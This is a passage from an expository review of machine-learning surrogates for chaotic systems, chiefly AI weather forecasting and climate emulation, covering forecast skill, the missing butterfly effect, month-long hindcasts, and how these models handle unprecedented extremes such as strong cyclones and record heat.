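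These tests solve only part of the problem McGreivy and Hakim found. They prevent researchers from reporting only their best score, but none of the twelve scores measures speed, so a high rank does not show that a surrogate is faster than an efficient solver.

### Extrapolating from published successes

Of the 82 papers, 14 (17%) claimed that machine learning beat a standard solver in a fair comparison. A forecaster who took all 82 at face value would put the share of wins at 93%. The true share is probably higher than 17%, because a method tested against a weak baseline might still beat a strong one. Three of the ten networks in the reruns kept some advantage, and if the same proportion held for the 60 papers with weak baselines, the share would be about 39%. Unpublished failures would lower it by an unknown amount.

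Selective reporting can also create a false trend. Suppose that surrogates are on average exactly as fast as solvers, but that results scatter widely, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of three. The best of ten attempts would then typically show a speed-up of about 5, and the best of a thousand about 35. If the field grew from ten attempts to a thousand and published mainly its best results, the record speed-up would rise sevenfold without any improvement in the methods. A forecast that extrapolated this rise would mistake growth in the number of attempts for progress in the methods.

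McGreivy advises readers to treat impressive results in AI for science with "instinctive skepticism". This makes sense when the same people build a model, choose the comparison and decide whether to publish. Skepticism is less justified when outsiders can check the result, as with a hidden test or a computer-checked proof. Even then, a forecaster needs to know how many attempts failed, because a verified success doesn't show how often AI will succeed.

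## Global weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the best-known success of learned surrogates. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI models now rival physics-based ones at lead times from a few hours to about a month, with far less computation. Their accuracy seems surprising because the atmosphere is turbulent, and surrogates of much simpler turbulent flows stop predicting the eddies accurately within a few turnover times.

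### Training on past weather

Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave large gaps in the record of the atmosphere. To fill them, forecasting centres run a physics-based model over past decades and keep correcting it with observations from the time. The result, called a reanalysis, is a complete history of the weather on a regular grid. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with a grid point about every 25 kilometres.

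Pangu-Weather, a typical example from the Chinese company Huawei, takes in temperature, humidity, two components of the wind and geopotential (roughly, the height at which the air has a given pressure) at each grid point for 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus four surface variables. The input for a single moment is about 70 million numbers. The network learned from 39 years of ERA5 to predict these numbers 24 hours later, so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of ten steps. Separate networks with steps of one, three and six hours fill in the times between. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, starts from two states six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second.

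Both models give a single forecast and are trained to minimize average error, so they blur whatever they cannot predict. Newer probabilistic models, such as DeepMind's GenCast, generate many possible forecasts, and the spread among them indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

AI models still depend on physics-based ones. Beucler and colleagues point out that a physics-based model helped produce the training data and, in most cases, also helps produce the starting state of each new forecast.

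### Forecast skill in 2026

Forecasters often measure skill by the anomaly correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions for the place and date. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. If the forecast varies as much as the real weather, a correlation of 0.6 means an error of about 0.9 standard deviations. This threshold is more lenient than most of those used for small chaotic systems.

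*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangu-Weather's forecasts of the geopotential about five and a half kilometres up were useful for 9.3 days, and those from the team's own similar but coarser network for 9.1. Physics-based forecasts are about as good. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model, from the same starting states. After three days, Pangu-Weather's errors in upper-level wind were only marginally smaller than ICON's. Pangu-Weather needed 16 hours of processor time for its set of forecasts, while ICON needed 2,900.

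With Lyapunov exponents of 0.2 to 0.4 per day, 9.3 days is 1.9 to 3.7 Lyapunov times. In Selz and Craig's runs, the squared difference between forecasts from slightly different starts grew by a factor of 1.7 per day in ICON and 2.2 in Pangu-Weather. These rates correspond to exponents of 0.27 and 0.39 per day, which support the range used here. Forecasts from the best surrogates of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation last two to five times as many Lyapunov times, but they start from perfect data. By the perfect-model formula, a starting error of 2% to 14% would by itself end a weather forecast after 9.3 days.

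Beyond ten days, how AI models compare with physics-based ones depends on what the forecast is for. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models and three physics-based systems at lead times of 10 to 15 days during six recent heatwaves. Only two of the nine, the AI models FuXi and ArchesWeather, had a lower average temperature error over land worldwide than a forecast of normal temperatures for the date. Their errors were 8.0% and 5.3% lower, largely because they smoothed the temperature map towards normal.

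Smoothed forecasts are poorly suited to heat warnings. Decancq and colleagues counted heat as extreme when the temperature was at least two standard deviations above normal, and measured the share of it that each model correctly forecast. For FuXi and ArchesWeather, the share was mostly less than 10%. The best AI model on this measure, ECMWF's AIFS, forecast 17.7% ten days ahead and 11.2% fifteen days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, forecast a larger share than any of the AI models. Within the heatwave regions, the IFS did about as well at 15 days as AIFS did at 10. The American physics-based system had the largest share, 37% at ten days, but it also predicted about 40% more extreme heat than occurred.

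AIFS was nevertheless the most accurate of the nine at predicting temperatures in the heatwave regions. In six cities, its error was 41.5% lower than the error from simply predicting normal temperatures, compared with 26.4% lower for the IFS. An electricity planner might therefore prefer AIFS, but the IFS might be the better choice for someone who must not miss a dangerous day.

All six AI models in this comparison give a single forecast, which is probably a bigger reason for the missed extremes than the use of AI in general. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares two probabilistic AI models with the IFS ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The AI models predicted extreme heat, including record heat, better at every lead time tested, although the comparison used the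 2022 version of the ensemble.

### Why reanalysis data are a favourable case

Duraisamy calls weather forecasting on reanalysis data a "sweet spot" for surrogates and gives several reasons:

- At a resolution of 25 kilometres, the data are much smoother than the real atmosphere. He puts the Reynolds number of the real atmosphere at around 10¹² and that of the smoothed version at 1,000 to 10,000.
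- Ten days is only about one turnover of the largest atmospheric waves, and three to five doublings of a small error. The forecast ends before errors in the fine detail have spread to the large scales.
- The usual scores depend mostly on large-scale patterns, so a forecast can miss all the smaller weather systems and still score very well.
- ERA5 is itself most reliable at large scales, which are also the scales that networks learn best.
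- Decades of good data exist for the very system that forecasters want to predict. An engineer designing a new engine has nothing comparable.

The short lead times and forgiving scores also help physics-based forecasts, so they cannot explain why AI models caught up. The smooth and plentiful data help networks in particular. One trained network can also serve many users several times a day for years, which easily justifies the computation spent on training. Duraisamy accepts that these surrogates are accurate and useful, and argues from the list that other chaotic systems with many scales will be harder.

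### The two-week limit

The idea that weather is unpredictable beyond about two weeks dates from the 1960s. In 1966, Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days, and extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks. In 1969, Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to give a deeper reason for the limit, the multi-scale butterfly effect. Smaller errors grow faster, so the limit stays finite however small the initial error is.

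Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how this happens in the atmosphere:

1. Tiny errors grow extremely fast where moist air rises and releases heat as it condenses. Within 6 to 12 hours, the forecast has its clouds in the wrong places.
2. Waves carry the disturbance outwards, and the surrounding winds adjust to it.
3. The error keeps growing in the large-scale winds until, after about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns are wrong.

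Today's forecasts start at the third stage, because measurement errors already affect the large scales. Earlier work by Selz and others suggests that the butterfly effect would dominate only once starting errors fell to about 10% of their present size. *AI Meets Its Match: The Butterfly Effect*, an article in the magazine Eos, also concludes that this effect does not yet limit practical forecasts.

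A simple calculation shows why the 10% threshold matters. Suppose a forecast now lasts ten days, errors grow at 0.3 per day, and any error below 10% of the present level doubles every hour until it reaches 10%.

| Starting error | Horizon without the butterfly effect | Horizon with it |
|---|---|---|
| Present level | 10 days | 10 days |
| 10 times smaller | 17.7 days | 17.7 days |
| 100 times smaller | 25.4 days | 17.8 days |
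| 1,000 times smaller | 33.0 days | 18.0 days |

The first tenfold improvement adds more than a week, and the next adds three hours. In reality, smaller errors grow faster, so later improvements would add even less.

Simulations with detailed physics give similar limits. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite estimates of about 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter in the real atmosphere, as he later acknowledged. The two-week limit is therefore an estimate from models and has not been proven for the real atmosphere.

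### AI models without a butterfly effect

Selz and Craig tested whether Pangu-Weather reproduces the butterfly effect by shrinking the usual differences between ECMWF's possible starting states by a factor of a thousand. In ICON, a physics-based model, the squared difference between forecasts grew several hundredfold within the first three hours. In Pangu-Weather it grew only about threefold in three days and was by then 100,000 times too small. Pangu-Weather magnified tiny differences at nearly the same rate as ordinary ones. If the atmosphere behaved this way, better measurement could extend forecasts without limit.

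Pangu-Weather behaved much more realistically with differences of the usual size. Its forecasts diverged in roughly the same places as ICON's, but their squared spread was about half as large after three days.

In 2026, Selz and Craig repeated the test with Pangu-Weather and five other AI models, including GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based solver for large-scale flow with a neural network for clouds and other small processes. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. One group showed no rapid error growth. In the others, the growth came from numerical noise in the computation, and for some of them the result changed when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. Neither size nor architecture made much difference, so they suspected the training data. All their runs began on the same day in June 2021, which they chose for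 its strong storms over North America.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same date to test four probabilistic models: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and an ensemble version of NeuralGCM. Each model produced 50 forecasts for the next five days. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, and grew at a realistic rate at large scales. But Chen and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of these differences at small scales.

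Their evidence for this comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At scales of about 400 kilometres, the other three models' forecasts already differed as much as they could at the first step, so the differences could not grow rapidly. NeuralGCM's forecasts started with differences more than ten times smaller, which should have grown quickly but did not, possibly because its training ignored errors at such fine scales. A fairer test of the other three would start each model's forecasts much closer together, as Selz and Craig did with GenCast.

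### Networks that predict the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause by training networks to predict backwards in time, from the state of the weather to its state 24 hours earlier. They used the same architecture and data as for an ordinary forecast but swapped the inputs and outputs. On ERA5, the backward predictions were useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts.

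Computing an earlier state of the atmosphere from a later one should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase fine detail. In a metal bar, for example, a temperature ripple with wavenumber k fades as exp(−κk²t), where κ measures how well the bar spreads heat. Backwards in time, the ripple grows as exp(κk²t). If one ripple fades by a factor of e in a day, a ripple ten times finer fades by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A calculation that goes back one day therefore magnifies any rounding error in the finer ripple by the same factor. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of a small model atmosphere backwards, the solution blew up almost immediately.

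The networks did not have this problem because their training data contain little of the fine detail in which such errors grow rapidly. The gap between 6.5 and 9.1 days suggests that some irreversibility remains even in the coarse data. The gap was larger in the tropics, where friction and heating are stronger, and in data from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. PlaSim uses no observations, so the corrections that go into a reanalysis cannot explain the gap.

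### Coarse data in the Lorenz 96 system

To vary the amount of detail directly, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, which Lorenz designed as a toy atmosphere. Eight slow variables X stand for large-scale weather around a circle, and each is coupled to 32 fast variables Y that stand for small-scale processes such as clouds. With their settings, the equations are

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 Y values coupled to Xᵢ)

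dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

By convention, one unit of time stands for about five days. The team trained twelve networks of identical design, six to run forwards and six backwards. Half received only X, and the others received X and Y. Their steps were one, five or ten times as long as the numerical solver's. The table compares the two extremes, with errors measured only on the large-scale variables.

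| | X only, longest step | X and Y, shortest step |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | lowest | about 7 times as large |
| Growth rate of tiny errors in X | about an eighth of the true rate | close to the true rate |
| Predicting the past | works for a while | blows up |
| Butterfly-like error growth | absent | present |

The network with complete data behaved more like the true system but forecast it less accurately. The full system's Lyapunov time is about five hours on the weather scale, and a growth rate one-eighth as high lengthens it to about a day and a half. The one-eighth figure is rough because the team measured growth over a short window of only four steps of the coarse network.

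All twelve networks minimized squared error, so this kind of training does not by itself remove the butterfly effect. Step length does not fully explain its absence either, because networks that received only X showed no clear butterfly effect even with the solver's own short step. The missing variables therefore also matter. This result supports Selz and Craig's suspicion about the training data and makes it more specific. The butterfly effect is missing because the data leave out small, fast motions, and it would be missing even if the data contained no observational corrections.

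Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the real atmosphere, using Pangu-Weather's four published networks. They ran each network on its own, without retraining. At shorter time steps, small differences grew faster, starting at the smallest scales, and the length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days with a 24-hour step to 2.0 days with a one-hour step.

This second experiment is harder to interpret, because a network with a one-hour step makes 24 times as many predictions per day, and each adds an error. If the one-hour network's error per step were a third of the 24-hour network's, the surrogate formula with an exponent of 0.3 per day implies that its horizon would fall from 9.3 days to about 3, with no change in how fast errors grow. The real drop is probably smaller, since some errors cancel, but repeated steps could still account for much of the loss. The one-hour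 network also produced unphysical patterns near the poles and too much variation at the smallest scales. The Lorenz 96 experiments are therefore better evidence that missing detail is the cause.

### How leaving out detail can lengthen a forecast

In a physics-based model, a finer grid usually improves the forecast. A coarse grid cannot represent individual clouds, so scientists have to write approximate rules for how clouds affect the winds, and those rules are a major source of error. A network trained on coarse data needs no such rules because it learns the average effect of clouds from that data.

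Predicting the average effect of clouds also has an advantage over simulating each one. After a few hours, no model can predict where individual storm clouds will be, so a detailed simulation puts many of them in the wrong places. As with turbulent eddies, this produces a larger squared error than predicting the average. The misplaced clouds also disturb the simulated winds, and the disturbance spreads to larger scales. A network that includes only the clouds' average effect avoids this extra error.

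A coarse network cannot predict how clouds will disturb the winds. Leaving out detail removes errors that a detailed model would add, but it doesn't make the atmosphere more predictable. Errors grow slowly inside the network because it has learned a simplified system. A scientist who used that rate to estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted would probably overestimate it.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think coarse data also help explain why AI forecasting works with only 40 years of records. In 1994, Huug van den Dool estimated that forecasting the weather by finding a close match in the past would require about 10³⁰ years of data. Today's networks learn a smooth rule instead of looking up whole past states, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to similar storms elsewhere. Coarse data make that rule easier to learn because they don't capture the fastest error growth.

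### Hindcasts that stayed skilful for a month

Vonich and Hakim asked how long GraphCast could follow the real weather if it started from the best possible state. They used hindcasts, for which the outcome is already known, and searched for that state by gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network's weights. Here the weights stayed fixed and the starting state changed:

1. Start from the ERA5 state and forecast two days ahead.
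2. Measure the squared error against what happened, averaged over the whole forecast.
3. Work backwards through every six-hour step to find how a small change in each starting value would alter that error.
4. Move all the starting values slightly in the direction that reduces it, x → x − η ∂(error)/∂x, where η sets the size of the move.
5. After up to 100 repetitions, lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved state.

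Lengthening the forecast gradually matters because the error of a long chaotic forecast has many local minima, and a search that started with the full-length forecast would get stuck in one.

The team adjusted 732 starting states from 2020 so that the forecasts fit the following 14 days. This cut the squared error at day ten by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. To fit longer periods, they had to switch from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers because the adjustments became too fine for 32 bits. In 61 hindcasts fitted over 32 days, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days (5.5 to 11 Lyapunov times) and detectably higher than in unadjusted forecasts for 33 days (6.6 to 13 Lyapunov times).

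The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so they were not implausible. For most variables, the hindcasts varied about as much as the real weather, so blurring did not explain the result. Vonich and Hakim suggested that the atmosphere's large scales may be predictable for at least 30 days, and that fast-growing small errors may affect them only weakly. If so, AI models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect would matter less than it seems.

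One objection is that the method chooses the starting state using the weather it is meant to predict. The starting state has only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it has to reproduce, so the search cannot simply store the outcome in it. However, the search can make the forecast more accurate by introducing errors into the starting state that offset GraphCast's own.

To test whether the adjustments had only corrected errors in ERA5, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. If so, both models should have improved about equally. At day four, the adjustments cut GraphCast's squared error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. The benefit to Pangu-Weather was smaller at other lead times, and some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of GraphCast's two starting states and has a finer grid. Still, much of the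 improvement seemed specific to GraphCast.

### Adjusting the model instead

Vonich and Hakim tested the objection more directly in a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. For each of 36 dates in 2017, they kept the ERA5 starting state unchanged and separately adjusted GraphCast's weights to fit the following ten days. To keep the adjustment small, they used low-rank adaptation, which changes each large weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller matrices.

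| What the search could change | Reduction in GraphCast's squared error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 79% |
| Weights | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| Weights, with a new adjustment for each day | 87% |

Changing the model worked almost as well as changing the starting state, so a good fit to the known weather is not enough to tell which of the two was wrong. When the search could change both, the team varied how strongly it favoured changing one over the other, and this hardly affected GraphCast's error.

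To separate errors in the starting state from errors in GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim also tested changes to the starting state on Pangu-Weather. Their search could keep such a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. Otherwise, it could change only GraphCast's weights. The reductions below are in the unsquared error of the geopotential over ten days, with only the starting states adjusted.

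| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without a referee | 79% | 14% |
| With Pangu-Weather as referee | 31% | 21% |

The difference between the models shrank from 64 percentage points to 10 (the figures in the table are rounded). With its adjusted weights added back, GraphCast's reduction was 75%, so most of the correction that the referee rejected could be made in the model's weights instead. But when applied to the original ERA5 state rather than the matching starting state, those weights made the forecast only slightly better on the first day and worse by the fifth. They may have corrected faults in GraphCast that mattered only for that weather, or they may have been overfitted to the known outcome.

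The improvement that both models share is the most likely to reflect a better estimate of the atmosphere, although they could also share faults because both trained on ERA5. At Lyapunov exponents of 0.2 to 0.4 per day, cutting the error by 21% extends the forecast by roughly one day. That is a valuable gain in weather forecasting, but far less than the extra two and a half weeks in the original hindcasts. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that following the weather for 30 days is evidence of a longer predictability limit.

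### From hindcasts to real forecasts

In the hindcasts, GraphCast follows the real weather for about a month from some starting states. This does not prove that these states are closer to the truth than ERA5, or that a forecaster could find them in time, since each adjustment depends on the weather of the following two to four weeks.

Reusing past adjustments would do little to solve this problem. Vonich and Hakim averaged all 732 and found that they consistently strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which independent evidence suggests ERA5 underestimates. But adding this average to the starting states reduced the error by only 1% to 2% over 30 days. The rest of each adjustment was specific to the weather at the time, and for temperature, wind and geopotential the similarity between successive adjustments faded within one to one and a half days. Calculating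 an adjustment takes two weeks of observations, and by then it would have almost no bearing on the current weather.

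## Climate emulation and unprecedented extremes

A climate emulator is a surrogate that simulates the atmosphere, and sometimes the ocean, for decades or centuries. The atmosphere's Lyapunov time is two and a half to five days, so a century lasts 7,300 to 14,600 Lyapunov times, and the emulator's weather for any particular day is useless as a forecast. Scientists use emulators to estimate long-run statistics under given conditions, such as average summer rainfall when the sea is two degrees warmer. The atmosphere's exact starting state hardly affects these statistics.

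An emulator's speed matters because estimating how often rare events occur requires long records. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a one-in-three chance of appearing in a 40-year record. In 10,000 simulated years it should appear about 100 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10% if the emulator's statistics are accurate.

### Training for long-run statistics

The UChicago Data Science Institute explains that training for short-term accuracy works for very clean, detailed data, but that noisy or coarse data often produce an emulator with good short forecasts and the wrong long-run behaviour. To prevent this, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural operators to preserve invariant measures of chaotic attractors*, added a second term to the training loss:

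loss = one-step error + α × (difference in statistics)

where α sets how much the statistics count. They measured the difference in two ways.

In one version, experts choose the quantities that matter, such as global mean temperature. The loss then compares the distributions of these quantities in the emulator's output and in the data by optimal transport, the least movement that turns one set of values into the other. For a single quantity, this means sorting both sets and comparing them in order. If the emulator produces temperatures of 14, 10 and 12 degrees and the data contain 11, 18 and 13, the sorted pairs differ by 1, 1 and 4, or 2 on average. The order in time makes no difference, so this term does not penalise the emulator for putting a storm on the wrong day.

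The other version needs no expert input. A separate network learns features that distinguish one attractor from another by judging whether two stretches of data come from the same system or from versions with slightly different parameters. The emulator then learns to produce output with the same features as the data. This preserved the statistics nearly as well as optimal transport did.

### Better scores with worse dynamics

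Training rewards probabilistic surrogates for giving a high probability to what happened. Herz, Pals and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling*, found that a surrogate can improve on this score while its dynamics get worse. For a bell-shaped forecast with standard deviation s and error e, the score (lower is better) is, apart from a constant,

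ln s + e²/(2s²)

The first term penalises vague forecasts and the second penalises overconfident ones. Chaos makes the spread s grow as exp(λt), so the first term rises by 1 with every Lyapunov time. A forecast with the right spread still scores best. But the usual approximation can overestimate the spread of a long forecast, and training can then improve the score by making the surrogate less chaotic than the real system.

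Herz and colleagues found two other faults that a good score can hide. A surrogate can model its own errors as random noise, or its estimated uncertainty can be right on average but fail to rise when the system is unusually unpredictable. To address these faults, they score forecasts one step at a time, correct the state with each new observation before the next step, and use the learned dynamics to calculate how uncertainty grows. This improved both the scores and the long-run behaviour on a noisy Lorenz 96 system. They did not test climate emulators, so it is unclear how much these faults affect climate emulation.

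### The AIMIP comparison

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI models from six groups the same task. The models trained on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979–2014, then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. They did not receive carbon dioxide levels, which rise so steadily that a network can infer the date from them and memorise when each El Niño occurred.

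The tests covered average climate, warming trends, day-to-day variability, and the responses to El Niño and to a sea surface uniformly 2 or 4 °C warmer. Most of the AI models matched ERA5's average climate better than CM4, a physics-based model, but they had trained on ERA5 and nobody had tuned CM4 to it. Most also reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better. Their day-to-day variability was typically 2% to 10% too low, except for rainfall. Most underestimated the warming trend to some degree, even within the training period.

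They disagreed most about the warmer seas. The table leaves out the coarser of two versions of NeuralGCM.

| Model | Strong warming of 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer sea |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | captured fairly well | close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | captured fairly well | warming, but no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | underestimated | too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

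No observations exist for seas this warm, but physics-based models and theory predict that land should warm more than the sea, so land cooling is implausible. The three models that predicted it had also underestimated the recent warming. Seven models are too few to establish a rule, but a poor fit to recent trends may be an early sign that a model will do badly under larger changes.

The way models fill in sea temperature over land, where it has no value, does not explain the pattern. Some models use a constant, which stayed the same when the sea warmed. But ArchesWeather used such a constant and its land warmed, while ACE2.1-ERA5 did not use one and its land cooled.

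An emulator can also reproduce the distribution of daily weather but misrepresent how long conditions last. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, found that three ACE2 emulators largely reproduced the temperature extremes in their training data. In summer, however, the correlation between one day's land temperature and a later day's fell below 0.1 within 8 days, compared with 11 or 12 days in the training data. The emulators also lost most of the effect of soil moisture on later rainfall, which would be a serious fault in a study of drought.

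### Causes that always change together

An emulator that takes carbon dioxide as an input may be unable to separate the effects of carbon dioxide and sea temperature if the two rose together in its training data. Suppose air temperature T depends on sea temperature S and carbon dioxide C as T = aS + bC, and that C = kS throughout the historical record. The record then determines only the sum a + bk. If that sum is 1, an emulator fits equally well with a = 1 and b = 0, or with a = 0 and b = 1/k. If the sea alone warms by 4 degrees, the first version predicts 4 degrees of warming in the air and the second predicts none. More data in which C is proportional to S would not help to choose between them.

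*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) reports that earlier ACE emulators behaved unphysically when the sea warmed by 4 degrees or when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled. The team solved this by adding physics-based simulations to the training data in which sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. The new emulator reproduced its reference model in both cases, but it also inherits that model's errors because all its training data come from physics-based simulations. Beucler and colleagues argue that learning such responses from observations alone appears infeasible, since many of the conditions have never occurred.

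Delayed effects are also hard to learn from gradual changes. *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning* (2026) tested an emulator trained on gradual changes on a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The emulated temperature came within 1 °C of its final value in five years and then almost levelled off, whereas the real ocean would take centuries to warm fully. The paper suggests that the emulator had learned which climate goes with each level of carbon dioxide, but not how long the climate takes to reach it.

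### An emulator of ocean collapse

The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Extra fresh water in the north can weaken the circulation. It then carries less salt north, which weakens it further, and it may eventually collapse. In *Deep Learning Surrogates for Emulating Stochastic Climate Tipping Dynamics*, Hillier, Sleeman and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate to predict such collapses in a simple model that divides the world's oceans into six boxes.

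The surrogate received 50 years of a box-model simulation and continued it for up to 950 more, in three-month steps. It identified 97.7% of 389 Atlantic collapses, and the correlation between predicted and true collapse times was 0.93. For this test it also received the future random changes in freshwater flow, which no real forecaster would know. Without them, the correlation was 0.86. Hillier and colleagues then ran each case 1,000 times with different random changes. The average collapse time and its spread closely matched the box model's, with correlations above 0.96. The surrogate therefore did best at the statistical task of estimating how likely a collapse is by a given date.

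The reported 465-fold speed-up compares one graphics processor with one ordinary processor core. The surrogate ran 67,000 simulations in 4 minutes, while the box model took 31 hours to run the same number on one core, or 4 minutes on 472 cores. Making the training and test data took 40 hours on 16 cores, enough processor time to run the box model about 1.4 million times. A user would need at least that many further runs to save processor time overall. The surrogate also lets users calculate directly how its output responds to small changes in the inputs.

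Hillier and colleagues acknowledge that the box model is highly simplified and that chaos and random forcing limit the surrogate's precision. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that contained a collapse, but only about 1.5% of simulations with randomly chosen parameters contain one. If it gave a false alarm in 2% of the simulations without a collapse, false alarms would outnumber real collapses. And because its training data included thousands of collapses, its success does not show that a surrogate can predict a collapse without such examples. Most of the transformers in Zhai and colleagues' food-chain experiment failed to do so.

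### Removing the strongest cyclones

Climate scientists call an extreme event a gray swan if it is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They trained five networks on each of five datasets and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Because cyclones are too weak in the ERA5 reanalysis, they defined Categories 3 to 5 as ERA5 air pressures below 988 hectopascals, and Category 5 as those below 970.

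| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | fairly good, slightly too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | about the same |
| Category 3–5 cyclones everywhere (also a quarter) | barely stronger than the training limit |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the western Pacific only | many Pacific storms reached Category 5 |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic only | many Atlantic storms reached Category 5 |

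The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast the first day of strengthening with some skill, but then their predicted pressure stopped falling near 988 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than that, they predicted that it would weaken. They still forecast cyclone tracks and ordinary global weather as well as the other networks did, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

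Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped the networks a great deal, but training on strong storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures did not. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour, while storms at higher latitudes draw it from temperature contrasts, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts satisfied the physical balance between wind and pressure in a cyclone. Near the centre, even forecasts from the networks with full training data did not, so failure to learn this balance does not explain why only some of the networks failed.

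### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, the Dubai area received 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The weather models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the maximum in their training data for the area was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this was possible because the models had seen similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain. The paper calls this translocation, as opposed to extrapolation from weaker storms.

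To test for translocation, researchers trained GraphCast further on data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns well. This supports translocation, but less cleanly than the cyclone experiment does, because the altered data taught GraphCast that such storms bring little rain instead of just leaving out the heavy examples.

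Learned models can underestimate extreme events even when their training data includes stronger ones. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 millimetres of rain for five storms that brought more than 90, although its training data included a similar storm with 126. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this underestimate to spectral bias.

### Record weather and newer models

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real events, including about 163,000 local heat records in 2020. A record here is a value beyond anything in the training data for that place and month. ECMWF's physics-based model was more accurate than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on heat, cold and wind records at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record,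 as if their forecasts were softly capped near that record.

Those models give a single forecast. Some newer probabilistic models have since predicted record heat better than a physics-based ensemble, and cyclone forecasts have improved too. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, a probabilistic AI model, predicted locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, though it still predicted peak winds that were too weak. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, was also trained on a historical database of cyclones. Its forecasts of track, intensity and size were as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more later.

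Weak winds are therefore an avoidable fault of AI models. But none of these newer models had strong cyclones removed from its training data, so their success does not contradict the cyclone experiment's result. Sun and colleagues suggest using an AI model to guess which runs of a physics-based model are heading towards an extreme, and concentrating computation on those runs. The physics-based model then produces the unprecedented storm, which can be used as training data.

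### Extrapolation without chaos

Extrapolation can fail even without chaos, as with a simple pendulum. For swings of up to 10 degrees, the period varies by only 0.2%, so a surrogate trained on these swings could predict the same period for all of them and still score very well. At 90 degrees, the period is 18% longer than for a small swing. Anyone with the pendulum's equation can calculate this increase, but training on small swings would teach the surrogate very little about it.

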